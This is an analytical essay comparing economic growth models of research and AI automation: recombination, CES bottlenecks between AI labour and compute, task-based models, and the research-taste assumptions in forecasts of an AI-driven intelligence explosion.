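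This derivation does not replace the whole research equation. Jones still has to specify how fast researchers add ingredients, and does so with the usual power law, dN/dt = c · R^λ · N^φ. Long-run growth therefore still depends on growth in the number of researchers. If the best recipe improves as N^(1/k), where k is 1 for an exponential tail and 2 for a normal one, substituting gives

β = k · (1 − φ)

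When each researcher adds a constant number of ingredients a year, φ is 0, and β is 1 for the exponential tail and 2 for the normal. With a normal tail, β would match the US estimate of 3.1 only if φ were about −0.55, meaning that ingredients themselves get harder to add.

Some tails still don't give steady growth. If the logarithm of productivity follows a normal distribution, the tail is slightly too thick, so the growth rate keeps rising. The Gompertz distribution, which demographers use for human lifespans, has too thin a tail, so productivity rises by only a constant amount each year. The forecast therefore depends on whether a typical recipe's quality varies by amounts or by percentages, which is hard to settle from data on the few recipes people adopt.

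A more obvious objection is that nobody could evaluate so many recipes, since the forty-first ingredient adds another 1.1 trillion. By one account, the economist George Akerlof asked at an early seminar whether most combinations weren't like "chicken ice cream". Jones replies that people can dismiss bad combinations at a glance, just as chess grandmasters often find the best move without searching every line of play.

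The assumption of independent draws also looks doubtful, because two recipes that share 39 of their 40 ingredients will usually perform alike. Jones leaves this for later work but expects the result to hold if the correlation falls off quickly. The result also holds in one case with very strong correlation. If every ingredient adds or subtracts a fixed amount, the best recipe contains all the helpful ingredients, and its quality is again proportional to N.

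### Evidence from patents and drugs

The search model and the recipe model make different predictions about patents. In the search model, the Pareto tail makes records large, so a constant number of new records each year is enough for steady growth. In the recipe model, the tail is thin and each record is only slightly better than the last, so the number of new records each year has to grow exponentially.

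Patent counts no longer look constant. The US Patent Office granted 390,000 patents in 2019, including 186,000 to US inventors. Jones calculates that under Kortum's model the rise in patents would imply an eightfold increase in the rate of economic growth, which has not happened. Changes in patent law may explain part of the rise, but patenting increased in 121 of 129 technology classes between 1950 and 1990, before most of the rise. A measure of "breakthrough" patents, identified by text that differs from earlier patents and resembles later ones, rose more than twentyfold over the twentieth century.

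This evidence favours the recipe model, though not decisively. Breakthrough patents were roughly flat from 1950 to 1980, and a patent is only a rough stand-in for a record in productivity. The recipe model also doesn't easily explain why firms do research. If each improvement is proportionally smaller than the last, the profit from having the best product shrinks toward zero. Jones leaves this problem to future theories of competition.

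In *Innovation through Recombination*, Teng (2025) observed ingredients directly by breaking anti-allergic drugs down into functional groups, the chemical building blocks that determine how a molecule behaves. Of the new drugs from 1990 to 2010, 79% recombined known groups and only 13% introduced a new one. New groups have also become less common over time. In a model fitted to these data, removing recombination cuts growth by 80% in the short run and eliminates it in the long run. The drug counts are good evidence that recombination is common, at least in this area of medicine, but the growth figures also depend on the model.

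### Predicting which combinations will work

In the recipe model researchers evaluate every recipe, so there is nothing to gain from guessing well. Agrawal, McHale and Oettl (2019), in *Finding Needles in Haystacks*, gave prediction a role. Each researcher has access to A^φ of the A existing ideas, with φ between 0 and 1, so the share that one person can draw on falls as knowledge grows. These ideas make Z = 2^(A^φ) combinations, and each researcher's yearly discoveries are proportional to

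(Z^q − 1)/q

The exponent q (θ in the paper) measures how well researchers can pick out useful combinations from the rest. As q approaches 0, the expression approaches ln Z, which is about 0.69 · A^φ. The research equation then takes the standard form, with β = 1 − φ.

When q = 0, researchers search only near combinations they already know. A researcher with access to ten ideas who starts from a good combination and changes one element at a time has only ten alternatives to try, out of 1,024 combinations. Machine learning that predicts the value of more distant combinations makes q positive. The table shows discoveries per researcher when φ = 0.5.

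| Existing ideas | Ideas within one researcher's reach | q = 0 | q = 0.1 | q = 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 10 | 6.9 | 10 | 62 |
| 400 | 20 | 13.9 | 30 | 2,046 |
| 10,000 | 100 | 69 | 10,230 | about 2 × 10^15 |

The effect of better prediction therefore depends on the number of ideas, so it is not equivalent to adding a fixed number of researchers. Raising q from 0 to 0.1 multiplies discoveries by 1.4 when there are 100 ideas and by almost 150 when there are 10,000. With q fixed at 0.1, the growth rate of knowledge falls until A reaches about 530 and then rises without limit.

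Agrawal and colleagues avoid this explosion by assuming that q declines to zero as knowledge grows, because the number of combinations eventually overwhelms any search method. An AI system that raises q then speeds up growth for a while but leaves the long-run rate unchanged. They say the assumption appeals to them because ever-rising growth would break any reasonable growth model. The model therefore isn't evidence that AI-driven growth will stay bounded. AI that raises φ, for example by finding relevant papers, does increase the long-run rate. With λ = 1 and 1% population growth, raising φ from 0.5 to 0.6 increases it from 2% to 2.5%.

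In more recent work with the same co-authors, Oettl models research productivity as the product of four factors: choosing questions, forming ideas, generating designs and testing. AI has helped most with designs, where the space of possibilities is huge, the goal is clear and data are plentiful. Oettl argues that in drug discovery this has moved the bottleneck to clinical trials, which take more than ten years. But the formula doesn't produce a bottleneck, because when factors multiply, a tenfold improvement in design raises output tenfold however slow the trials are. Agrawal, McHale and Oettl (2026), in *AI in Science*, add that the gains from better AI grow with the share of scientists who are expert in using it.

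AlphaFold, an AI system that predicts the shapes of proteins, is a real example of better prediction widening the search. In *How Artificial Intelligence Shapes Science*, Hill and Stein (2026) find that basic research on proteins whose structure had been unknown rose by 15–40% relative to research on other proteins. They find no sign so far that early-stage drug development has turned to these proteins.

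### Choosing nearer or more distant combinations

In *Bridging Distant Ideas* (Bazzichi, Riccaboni and Castellacci, 2026), firms choose how different the ideas they combine are. Combinations of more distant ideas fail more often but add more knowledge when they succeed. In the baseline simulation, a success at distance 1 doubles the stock of knowledge, and one at distance 2 multiplies it by 2.5. AI performs a fraction f of research tasks and helps most with distant combinations. Moving from no automation to full automation roughly doubles the success rate at distance 1 and nearly quadruples it at distance 2.

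This alone would lead firms to attempt more distant combinations, but AI also makes research cheaper and faster for rivals, who then end a successful firm's monopoly sooner. A distant discovery gives those rivals more to build on. Beyond some level of automation, firms may do better with nearer combinations that prolong their monopolies.

The growth rate of knowledge is the number of discoveries per year times the logarithm of the factor by which each one raises knowledge. In the baseline simulation, firms choose the most distant combinations when AI does about 80% of research tasks. Growth keeps rising past that point because discoveries become more frequent. In a second simulation, distant discoveries are more valuable, rivals have more to build on, and there is less congestion among researchers. Distance then peaks at about 25% automation, and growth slows once automation passes about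 70%.

The slowdown depends heavily on how much a distant discovery helps rivals. If near and distant discoveries help them equally, more automation always leads firms to attempt more distant combinations. Bazzichi and colleagues chose the numbers for illustration rather than estimating them from data. In the main version of the model, they also assume that the price of AI rises in step with wages, which rules out the acceleration that ever-cheaper AI might bring. Because the mechanism works through monopoly profits, it applies better to companies than to universities.

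Evidence on whether AI narrows research is mixed. Oettl cites an analysis of 41 million natural-science papers by Hao and colleagues, in which scientists who used AI published three times as many papers, while the range of topics shrank by 4.6%. The narrower range is consistent with AI encouraging nearer combinations, but academic scientists don't earn monopoly profits from their papers. A simpler explanation is that people use AI tools where data are already plentiful because the tools work best there. AlphaFold had the opposite effect, perhaps because it supplied information about proteins that researchers had lacked.

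Theorists also disagree about whether research becomes more or less novel as AI advances. In models by the economist Joshua Gans, which Bazzichi and colleagues review, AI of limited ability favours incremental research, and only highly capable AI leads scientists to attempt more novel work. In *Bridging Distant Ideas*, by contrast, firms become more cautious at high levels of automation.

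## Choosing how researchers and research tools combine

Most models of search and recombination measure research effort by the number of researchers or the number of ideas tried, and leave out equipment. This omission matters little while thinking and equipment grow together. But if AI multiplies the thinking while laboratories, telescopes and computers keep growing at their old pace, the forecast depends on the function that combines the two.

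Modellers mostly choose among four functions to combine cognitive input L with research tools K. The table shows the research effort each function gives as L grows from one unit and K stays at one, with both inputs equally weighted.

| Function | Research effort | L rises tenfold | L rises 100,000-fold | L rises without limit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Addition | (L + K)/2 | 5.5 | 50,000 | no ceiling |
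| Cobb-Douglas | √(L · K) | 3.2 | 316 | no ceiling |
| CES, ρ = −0.2 | [(L^ρ + K^ρ)/2]^(1/ρ) | 2.8 | 20 | 32 |
| CES, ρ = −1 | 2LK/(L + K) | 1.8 | 2.0 | 2 |
| Minimum | the smaller of L and K | 1 | 1 | 1 |

Under addition, thinking and equipment can substitute for each other. A chemist, for example, can either calculate how a reaction will go or run it. Extra thinking never loses its value, and research could continue with no equipment at all. Under Cobb-Douglas, research without equipment is impossible, but biologists could do any amount of research with one microscope if enough of them thought carefully about what they saw. Each tenfold rise in L multiplies effort by 3.2, however large L already is. Under the minimum, people and tools work in fixed proportions, like drivers and lorries, so extra people achieve nothing until more tools arrive.

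The CES function with σ below 1 lies between Cobb-Douglas and the minimum. Its exponent ρ is negative, so the term a · L^ρ shrinks toward zero as L grows. Only the equipment term remains, which gives

ceiling = (1 − a)^(1/ρ) · K

With equal weights and K = 1, the ceiling on research effort is 2 at ρ = −1 and 2^5 = 32 at ρ = −0.2. Reaching 90% of the ceiling takes nine times as much thinking at ρ = −1 and about 230 million times as much at ρ = −0.2.

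The functions also imply different long-run growth rates when both inputs keep growing. Suppose thinking grows by 40% a year and equipment by 4%. Research effort eventually grows by 40% a year under addition, 22% under Cobb-Douglas with equal exponents, and 4% under the minimum or under CES with any σ below 1. With λ = 1 and the US estimate of 3.1 for β, technology then grows by 12.9%, 7.1% or 1.3% a year, respectively. So if thinking and equipment are complements, abundant AI labour raises the level of technology but not its long-run growth rate, unless new technology also makes equipment grow faster or work better.

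### How low the ceiling might be

Forethought's *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent a Software Intelligence Explosion?* (2025) applies the CES ceiling to AI research. L is the AI labour working on better algorithms, K is a fixed stock of compute, and R is the speed of software progress relative to today. L and K have equal weights.

| ρ | σ | Maximum speed of progress |
|---|---|---|
| −1 | 0.50 | 2 times today's |
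| −0.5 | 0.67 | 4 times |
| −0.4 | 0.71 | 6 times |
| −0.2 | 0.83 | 32 times |
| −0.15 | 0.87 | 102 times |
| −0.1 | 0.91 | 1,024 times |
| 0 | 1 | no maximum |

Economists' estimates for other activities, such as manufacturing, run from about −1.2 to −0.15. If these applied to AI research, even an unlimited supply of superintelligent researchers could speed it up by at most 2 to 100 times, depending on the estimate. The ceiling is very sensitive to σ when σ is near 1. An estimate of σ = 0.83, accurate to within 0.05, would be good by the standards of economics but would still allow a ceiling anywhere from 12 to 190 times.

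Forethought argues that the low ceilings are probably wrong for AI research. One reason is that economists typically estimate ρ from data in which the ratio of labour to capital varies by a factor of about two, whereas automated research could raise it by many orders of magnitude. Another is that estimates over longer periods tend to be closer to zero. Charles Jones has suggested that people are stuck with existing methods in the short run but later invent methods that suit the new mix of inputs. AI researchers might reorganize their work in days or weeks, but only if working out the new methods didn't require many slow experiments.

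The assumption that K is fixed is also doubtful. Laboratories use compute to run experiments, and better algorithms let them run more experiments of a given kind on the same chips. If progress made both thinking and experiments A times as productive, research effort would rise A-fold whatever the value of σ, because all four functions double their output when both inputs double. A sceptic can answer that the useful experiments are those nearly as large as the biggest training runs, which get larger as the field advances. Forethought replies that training runs have grown faster than the total supply of compute over the past ten years, so the world can now run fewer of these experiments, yet algorithmic progress hasn't slowed. This is fair evidence against a hard limit, but the number of researchers rose over the same years, which may have hidden a milder limit.

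AI companies may also have several routes to better systems, such as extrapolating from small experiments or building better software around an existing model. They need only one that doesn't depend heavily on compute. The route with the highest ceiling then determines how far they can get, so a σ averaged over all current methods would be too pessimistic.

The last argument infers ρ from the maximum speed of research. After talking to AI researchers about what they could do with unlimited thinking, Forethought considers a maximum speedup below 10-fold implausible and one below 30-fold doubtful, which puts ρ between −0.2 and 0. This range is based on informed judgment, not measurement. A thousandfold rise in AI labour speeds up research 10-fold at ρ = −0.2 and 32-fold at ρ = 0, so forecasts within the range diverge earlier than Forethought claims, which is after AI labour has grown about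 100,000-fold.

Forethought estimates a 10–40% chance of a software explosion, in which better algorithms have the same effect within a year as a 100,000-fold increase in training compute, without new hardware. *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?* takes a stricter theoretical view, treating elastic substitution between compute and labour as necessary for an intelligence explosion.

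### Is today's mix of inputs balanced?

Equal weights and equal starting inputs amount to an assumption about the present, namely that 1% more thinking and 1% more compute would each speed up research by 0.5%. To relax it, let s be the percentage gain from 1% more thinking today. A laboratory that spends its budget well spends the fraction s on thinking, so s is also a cost share. The ceiling, as a multiple of today's output, is then

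(1/(1 − s))^(σ/(1 − σ))

Charles Jones and Tonetti (2026), in *Past Automation and Future A.I*, derive this formula for an economy in which machines become infinitely productive at some tasks. The ceiling depends on s about as strongly as on ρ:

| Share s of thinking today | ρ = −1 | ρ = −0.4 | ρ = −0.2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 1.1 | 1.3 | 1.7 |
| 0.3 | 1.4 | 2.4 | 5.9 |
| 0.5 | 2 | 5.7 | 32 |
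| 0.7 | 3.3 | 20 | 410 |
| 0.9 | 10 | 316 | 100,000 |

It would be quite a coincidence if the inputs were balanced just now, and assuming balance at other starting points gives absurd answers. Suppose an AI company has today's computers but only one slow researcher, who supplies a ten-thousandth of today's thinking. A modeller there who assumed balance and ρ = −0.4 would conclude that extra thinking could make the company's research at most 5.7 times as fast. If real companies are the balanced ones, the correct limit is about 10,600 times. Likewise, a modeller at a company with today's staff and only an abacus would conclude that modern chips could make its research at most 5.7 times as fast.

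The recent history of AI makes the assumption look even odder, because research compute has grown far faster than the research workforce. Suppose the ratio of compute to thinking has risen 10,000-fold. If the inputs were balanced at the start and ρ is −0.4, the gain from 1% more compute has fallen from 0.5% to about 0.02%, and AI companies should have almost no use for more chips. If the inputs are balanced now, extra researchers were almost useless at the start. Neither is very believable. Either ρ is closer to zero or compute and thinking don't combine through a simple CES function.

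We can partly observe today's balance between researchers and compute, since AI companies pay very high salaries and also want more compute than they have. Neither input can therefore be close to worthless at the margin, which rules out values of s near 0 or 1. But this evidence doesn't distinguish s = 0.3 from s = 0.7, and at ρ = −0.2 those values give ceilings of 6 and 410 respectively.

A defender of the low ceiling can also measure research tools by the number of large experiments instead of by raw compute. Each large experiment has needed more compute as frontier models have grown, so the number of such experiments has changed much less than the number of chips. It is then no great coincidence that researchers and research tools stayed roughly in balance over a long period. This reply works only if research depends on experiments near the frontier scale, which Forethought disputes.

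Compute has also become much cheaper relative to wages, and a laboratory would respond by buying more compute per researcher even if the two were complements. The rising ratio of compute to researchers is therefore weak evidence that they are substitutes until someone compares it with the fall in price.

In the CES function, returns to extra thinking also diminish gradually, without the sudden break at the present level that critics sometimes suggest. At ρ = −0.4, making all researchers ten times slower would divide the speed of progress by 4.1, and making them ten times faster would multiply it by 2.4.

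I still put little weight on any ceiling calculated from equal shares. Inferring ρ from a plausible maximum has the same weakness. A maximum of 30 implies a ρ of about −0.2 when s is 0.5, but about −0.7 when s is 0.9.

### Dividing research into tasks

Benjamin Jones starts instead from what research organizations actually spend. In this model, research consists of a continuous range of tasks. People can do all of them, and machines, meaning laboratory instruments as well as AI, can do a fraction f. If r(j) is the output of task j, research effort is

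R = [∫ r(j)^ρ dj]^(1/ρ), with ρ below 0

The model adds human and machine work within each task, where the two are perfect substitutes and the laboratory uses whichever is cheaper. It combines the tasks with a constant elasticity of substitution (CES) function, in which people and machines working on different tasks are complements, because every project needs every task.

AI's effect on the rate of progress depends on three quantities: the share of tasks that machines perform (f), how good machines are at those tasks on average (M), and the strength of bottlenecks (ρ). The average M gives more weight to the tasks that machines do worst.

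The laboratory has a fixed budget D. A unit of output costs p_m on a machine task, which is the price of machine time divided by M, and p_h on a human task. To get the most from its budget, the laboratory spreads its money so that the last dollar adds equally to research effort on every task. Output on each task is then proportional to its unit cost raised to the power −σ. At ρ = −1, where σ is 0.5, a task with four times the unit cost gets half the output and twice the money. Putting these choices into the budget gives

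R = D/[f · p_m^(1−σ) + (1 − f) · p_h^(1−σ)]^(1/(1−σ))

At ρ = −1, the exponents inside the bracket are 1/2 and the bracket is squared. The machines' share of spending is the first term divided by the whole bracket.

For example, suppose machines do half the tasks and deliver four times as much per dollar as people, so p_m = 1 and p_h = 4. The bracket is then 0.5 + 1 = 1.5, and a third of the budget goes to machines. This matches the figure Benjamin Jones uses, since labour accounts for about two thirds of research spending in the United States and other rich countries. The rate of progress relative to today's is (1.5/bracket)².

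| Change in the machines | Bracket | Rate of progress |
|---|---|---|
| None | 1.5 | 1 |
| 10 times as good at their current tasks | 1.16 | 1.7 |
| 100 times as good at their current tasks | 1.05 | 2.0 |
| Infinitely good at their current tasks | 1 | 2.25 |
| Infinitely good at half of their current tasks | 1.25 | 1.44 |
| No better, but take over all human tasks | 1 | 2.25 |
| Infinitely good, and take over 25% of human tasks | 0.75 | 4 |
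| Infinitely good, and take over 50% of human tasks | 0.5 | 9 |
| Infinitely good, and take over 90% of human tasks | 0.1 | 225 |

The figure of 1.44 accounts for much non-labour spending going on buildings, materials and instruments that AI can't replace. The figure of 225 is an upper limit because it requires every machine in the laboratory to become infinitely good.

In the example, automating all human tasks with no improvement in quality helps only because machines already produce four times as much per dollar as people. If machines and people produced the same amount per dollar, full automation would not help.

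### Marginal returns to intelligence

Dario Amodei, the chief executive of the AI company Anthropic, has proposed thinking about the "marginal returns to intelligence", meaning how much being smarter helps with a given task. Benjamin Jones quantifies this as the percentage rise in the rate of progress from a 1% improvement in machines, which equals the machines' share of research spending. That share is about a third today and cannot exceed one.

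The return falls as machines improve, because the laboratory spends less on tasks that have become cheap. In the example, the machine share drops from 33% to 14% after a tenfold improvement and to 5% after a hundredfold one. Extending machines to more tasks raises the share again, so improving machines and extending them to more tasks reinforce each other.

Benjamin Jones defines transformative AI as AI that makes progress ten times faster, roughly the acceleration of the industrial revolution. At ρ = −1, a tenfold acceleration is impossible until machines take over slightly more than half of the tasks that people now do. If they take over 60%, they also have to become about 100 times as productive, and at 80%, about ten times. Amodei has described a "country of geniuses in a datacenter", with millions of AI copies working at 10 to 100 times human speed. By these figures, the copies would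 not produce a tenfold acceleration in a field where more than half of human research tasks need manual work, instruments or patients.

The answer therefore varies by field. Thinking makes up nearly all the work in pure mathematics and software design, but much less of it in drug development and particle physics. In a talk published by the San Francisco Fed as *Benjamin F. Jones* (2026), Jones expects AI to have its largest effects in jobs already done entirely on a computer.

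Fields of research are also complements, which creates a second layer of bottlenecks for the economy as a whole. If software improves ten times faster but construction, care and energy improve at their old pace, living standards rise little. Similarly, a person with a perfect heart can still die of kidney failure.

These multiples describe the rate of progress at the moment the machines improve, before rising difficulty slows it. With λ = 1 and β = 3.1, a permanent 225-fold rise in research effort eventually makes the level of technology 5.7 times what it would have been, and a 2.25-fold rise makes it 1.3 times as high.

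Benjamin Jones stresses that much smaller accelerations would still matter. Raising productivity growth from 1.8% to 2.6% a year would make people about 50 times as rich after 150 years, instead of about 15 times. With a positive β, though, a single improvement in AI wouldn't keep growth at 2.6%.

### Why one formula gives 1.5 and another 2.25

When s = 1/3 and σ = 0.5, the formula that Charles Jones and Tonetti derive gives a gain of 1.5 from infinitely good machines. Benjamin Jones gets 2.25 from the same values. The results differ because the two models treat the money that used to pay for machine tasks differently.

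The figure of 1.5 applies when the inputs to all other tasks stay constant. The calculation is the same as Amdahl's law in computer science, which gives the gain from speeding up part of a program. If a third of the running time disappears, the program takes two thirds as long and so runs 1.5 times as fast.

Benjamin Jones instead holds the total budget constant. Infinitely good machines cost nothing per unit of output, so the laboratory can spend the machines' third of the budget on human tasks. Spending on those tasks rises by a factor of 1.5, from two thirds of the budget to all of it. Because human tasks are now the only limit, research effort rises by a further factor of 1.5, for a total increase by a factor of 1.5 × 1.5 = 2.25.

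The extra factor is 1/(1 − s) for every value of σ. It adds one to the exponent σ/(1 − σ), so the general formula with a movable budget is (1/(1 − s))^(1/(1−σ)).

| σ | Other inputs fixed | Budget moves to the remaining tasks |
|---|---|---|
| 0.25 | 1.14 | 1.7 |
| 0.5 | 1.5 | 2.25 |
| 0.75 | 3.4 | 5.1 |

The assumption of a movable budget fits a single laboratory, which can hire more experimenters at the going wage. Benjamin Jones defends the assumption of constant wages on the grounds that research is only about 3% of the economy. But if AI improved every laboratory at once, they would all compete for the same experimenters, and some of the money would go into higher pay. Until more people had trained, the gain for the whole research sector would be between 1.5 and 2.25.

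Holding inputs fixed makes sense for a whole economy, which has no outside supply of workers to hire. Charles Jones and Tonetti imagine machines becoming infinitely productive at cognitive work that now accounts for a third of US income. With σ = 0.3, total output rises by just under a fifth. If only software, which accounts for 2% of income, becomes infinitely productive, output rises by less than 1% at the same σ.

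### How strong the case for bottlenecks is

Benjamin Jones takes ρ = −1 mainly from earlier work with Mohammad Ahmadpoor on teams of scientists and inventors, which compared people with one another rather than with machines. A value near −1 is also to be expected in projects whose steps must follow one another, because the times of the steps add up and the overall speed is a harmonic mean of their speeds. If designing a drug takes two years and testing it takes ten, instant design makes the project only 1.2 times as fast. A company that can test many drugs at once may still get more drugs a year, so this argument applies better to the speed of a single project than to the output of a field.

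Sensitivity to mistakes is another sign of bottlenecks. A research project with 50 essential steps, each 98% reliable, succeeds only 36% of the time, even though 98% would be an excellent mark on an exam, where the score is an arithmetic average. For this reason, Benjamin Jones warns against using average benchmark scores to measure M. A more useful benchmark would divide a real project into tasks and compare the cost and reliability of people and AI on each. PaperBench, for instance, breaks the replication of 20 machine-learning papers into 8,316 separately graded tasks. Researchers could then vary the inputs to particular tasks to estimate ρ directly.

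The historical argument is that research has already absorbed some nearly infinite improvements without explosive progress. A computer can run in seconds a statistical analysis that would take an economist a lifetime by hand, yet economics hasn't advanced at anything like that rate. In the San Francisco Fed talk, Benjamin Jones argues that "bottlenecks kill infinities", noting that computing per dollar has improved by a factor of about 10^17 over five decades, while US productivity has only roughly tripled.

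These examples count against addition, but less clearly against Cobb-Douglas. If calculation had an exponent of 0.02 in economic research, a billionfold improvement would multiply research effort by only 1.5, even with no ceiling on the gains. Modest gains from a vastly improved tool may mean that other tasks are bottlenecks, or only that the tool did a small part of the work. To tell which, one would need to know calculation's share of costs before it became cheap, and whether that share then fell. Charles Jones and Tonetti offer some evidence of this kind for the whole economy. The share of US business income that goes to computers and related equipment fell from about 4.3% around 2000 to 3.0% recently, even as computing power grew enormously. Complements would produce a falling share, whereas Cobb-Douglas implies a constant one.

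### When AI and people do different steps

Some models give AI and people separate stages of research instead of letting them compete for tasks. Whether this creates a bottleneck depends on how the stages combine. Oettl multiplies four factors together, which is the Cobb-Douglas case, so there is no bottleneck. Agrawal and colleagues also divide research into stages. They expect AI to help more in biology, which is rich in data, than in physics, where the anomalies that prompt new theories are scarce.

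Mi, Xie and colleagues (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence and the Brain*, build a two-stage model that fits none of the four functions. AI first condenses the stock of knowledge into a smaller amount of refined knowledge, and human researchers then create new ideas from it. If N is the stock of knowledge and Q is the level of AI, refined knowledge is x = N/Q, so better AI leaves people with less to read. Each researcher's productivity is proportional to

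exp[u · ln x − v · (ln x)²]

The first term represents the inspiration people draw from existing knowledge, and the second represents the burden of absorbing it. With u = 1 and v = 0.5, productivity rises from 1 at x = 1 to a peak of 1.65 at x = 2.7, then falls back to 1 at x = 7.4. Researchers are most productive when they have enough material to supply ideas but not so much that it overwhelms them.

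Steady growth requires x to stay constant, so knowledge and AI have to grow at the same rate. Long-run growth is therefore proportional to the rate of AI progress and doesn't depend on the number of researchers. In a middle range, which Mi and colleagues call the "AI trap", faster AI progress makes each researcher less productive, because AI filters out material that would have been useful. The economy still grows faster, but only because a larger share of people move into research.

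In the four standard functions, increasing one input never reduces research effort. In this model, better AI can reduce it even when the number of researchers stays the same, because the model is built on the assumption that AI helps only by discarding information. An AI system that summarized a field and also let researchers look up anything in the original literature would relieve the burden on researchers without losing information.

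Mi and colleagues also assume that only the human brain creates new ideas. GNoME, a Google DeepMind system for discovering materials, is a counterexample. Benjamin Jones says in the San Francisco Fed talk that GNoME learned from the known stable materials and proposed about ten times as many new ones. People then have to make and test these materials, so AI supplies the ideas and the human bottleneck comes afterwards. The task model can represent this by counting idea generation as a machine task, but the two-stage model would need a different second stage.

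## Choosing how the quality of intelligence enters

Most growth models count researchers and treat them all as equally able. This does little harm while researchers' average ability changes slowly, but AI systems may come to outnumber human researchers and think better than any of them. A modeller can include quality in at least four ways. Ability can multiply the number of researchers, enter the research equation as a separate factor, raise the chance of solving a given problem, or improve the choice of experiments.

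### Multiplying the headcount

The simplest form is L = Q · N, where N is the number of researchers and Q is their average ability. Doubling everyone's ability then has the same effect as doubling the number of researchers. Tadepalli objected that, under this form, enough first-year students could replace a leading researcher.

The form also has a less obvious drawback, which is that the crowding exponent applies to all research effort and so shrinks the benefit of abler researchers as well as the benefit of more researchers. At λ = 0.5, and leaving equipment out, researchers who are ten times as able make only 3.2 times as many discoveries. This reduction makes sense for ten times as many people, because they will duplicate some of one another's work, but it is hard to see why it should apply when the same people think better.

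### A separate factor with its own exponent

Giving quality its own exponent κ avoids the problem:

dA/dt = c · Q^κ · R^λ · A^(1−β)

A 1% rise in quality now raises the rate of discovery by κ%, whatever the crowding exponent is. If quality grows at the rate g_Q and research effort at g_R, technology settles at a growth rate of

g = (κ · g_Q + λ · g_R)/β

With κ = 1, β = 3.1 and constant research effort, quality that improves by 10% a year supports technology growth of 3.2% a year. Human ability can't improve by 10% a year for long, but the ability of AI systems might.

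Q is hard to measure. An IQ score gives a person's place in a population, so "twice the IQ" has no clear meaning. Like β, κ therefore depends on the scale the modeller chooses. The modeller can instead define quality by its effect, for instance as the value of the average experiment a person proposes, which makes κ equal to 1 by definition. *Occupational Tasks, Automation, and Economic Growth* (Tritsaris, 2025) separates AI from human research in a different way, by giving "autonomous knowledge generation" its own component in a growth model.

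### The chance of solving a problem

Psychologists who design tests use item response theory, in which the chance of answering a question depends on the gap between a person's ability z and the question's difficulty d. A common version is

p = 1/(1 + e^(d − z))

Harashima (2012) built a model of productivity on this theory in *A Theory of Intelligence and Total Factor Productivity*. In the model, ordinary workers fix small, unexpected faults, and productivity rises with their "fluid intelligence", the capacity to solve new problems by reasoning. Harashima assumed that machines can't solve unexpected problems at all, which is no longer true of AI systems.

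The same formula can describe research. Suppose that one researcher has ability 0 and another has ability 5, and that people working on a problem succeed or fail independently. The last column shows how many of the weaker researchers together have the same chance of success as the stronger one alone.

| Difficulty of the problem | Chance at ability 0 | Chance at ability 5 | Weaker researchers needed |
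|---|---|---|---|
| −5 | 99.3% | 99.995% | 2 |
| 0 | 50% | 99.3% | 7 |
| 5 | 0.7% | 50% | 103 |
| 10 | 0.005% | 0.7% | 148 |

On the hardest problems the number levels off at e^5, or about 148, so this version becomes a headcount multiplier again. Psychologists also use a version based on the normal curve, which has thinner tails. In that version the number never levels off, and a researcher two units more able matches about 130 weaker ones at difficulty 3 and about 4,700 at difficulty 5. Both figures assume that attempts are independent, because if the weaker researchers all fail for the same reason, adding more of them will not solve the problem.

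### Choosing better experiments

An able researcher may also get more from the same equipment by running the right experiments. This effect matters most when thinking and equipment are complements. Suppose the CES function has σ = 0.5 and equal weights, researchers and equipment both start at one unit, and quality rises tenfold.

| What the gain in quality multiplies | Research effort | Ceiling with unlimited researchers |
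|---|---|---|
| No gain | 1 | 2 |
| The number of researchers | 1.8 | 2 |
| The output of each unit of equipment | 1.8 | 20 |
| The whole of research effort | 10 | 20 |

If quality multiplies headcount, fixed equipment limits its effect, and even infinite ability could only double research effort. Better selection of experiments raises that limit by making each unit of equipment as productive as ten. The last row is probably the most realistic for selection, because skipping a bad experiment saves labour as well as equipment.

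Selecting experiments better also has limits. If one in twenty of a laboratory's experiments leads to an improvement, knowing in advance which ones will succeed can make research at most twenty times as productive. Going further requires thinking of experiments the laboratory wasn't already considering, or learning more from each one. *You can't skip exploration* lists the amount learned from each experiment as a separate factor in research output, alongside the number of experiments and the quality of exploration.

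### Research taste in the AI Futures Model

The AI Futures Model, which forecasts when AI systems will automate AI research and how fast they will improve afterwards, relies heavily on this fourth option. It divides the skills of AI research into coding and "research taste". Coding determines how quickly a laboratory can carry out experiments. *AI Futures Timelines and Takeoff Model* (2025) defines research taste as skill at setting research directions, selecting experiments and learning from them.

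The model first combines coding labour and computing power into experiment throughput X, using a CES function with ρ at about −0.155. It then multiplies throughput by taste:

R = T · X

Since ρ is negative, throughput has a ceiling no matter how much coding is available. The developers are very unsure where it lies. Their 90% interval for the speed of research with unlimited coding runs from 2 to 201 times today's. Taste has no such ceiling in this equation, and doubling it doubles research effort whatever the supply of chips. The scenario *AI 2027*, quoted in *LLMs don't have superhuman research taste*, forecasts taste above the human range for the same reason, because without such taste hardware and waiting times would bring sharply diminishing returns.

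The developers set the median researcher's taste at 1 and assume that each standard deviation multiplies taste by the same factor. They give a researcher at the 99.9th percentile, 3.1 standard deviations above the median, a taste of 3.7, which implies a factor of 1.53. An AI system's taste rises by a fixed number of standard deviations each time its "effective compute", meaning training compute multiplied by software efficiency, grows by a given factor. An AI system nine standard deviations above the median would have a taste of about 45.

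No known researcher is nine standard deviations above the median, so this is a long extrapolation. The developers surveyed 12 people, whose answers suggest that the factor stays about constant between the median and the top of the human range. They also cap taste, so its growth eventually slows.

Under these assumptions, taste is a power of effective compute, E^m. The exponent m is proportional to the slope (how fast AI systems climb the scale) times the logarithm of the ratio of the top researcher's taste to the median researcher's. If m is greater than β, improvements in taste alone can make progress accelerate, even with a fixed supply of chips. The developers call this a "taste-only singularity", and its probability was 38% under Eli Lifland's 2025 parameters.

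*Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* (2026) revises the estimates. The last column below, calculated from each forecaster's medians, compares the resulting values of m.

| Forecaster | Slope | Top-to-median ratio | m relative to the first row |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lifland, 2025 | 2.1 | 3.7 | 1 |
| Lifland, 2026 | 2.3 | 4 | 1.16 |
| Brendan Halstead, 2026 | 2.69 | 4.35 | 1.44 |
| Daniel Kokotajlo, 2026 | 3 | 4 | 1.51 |

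Lifland's revision and Halstead's figures draw on a test of research taste by P-Zero Research, whose preliminary results put Anthropic's Claude Opus 5 level with expert humans. This is evidence that AI taste has improved fast, but the test uses tasks with verifiable answers, and a laboratory's most valuable choices may take years to prove right. *LLMs don't have superhuman research taste* instead ranks papers by how quickly they gain citations, which rewards fashionable topics as well as good ones.

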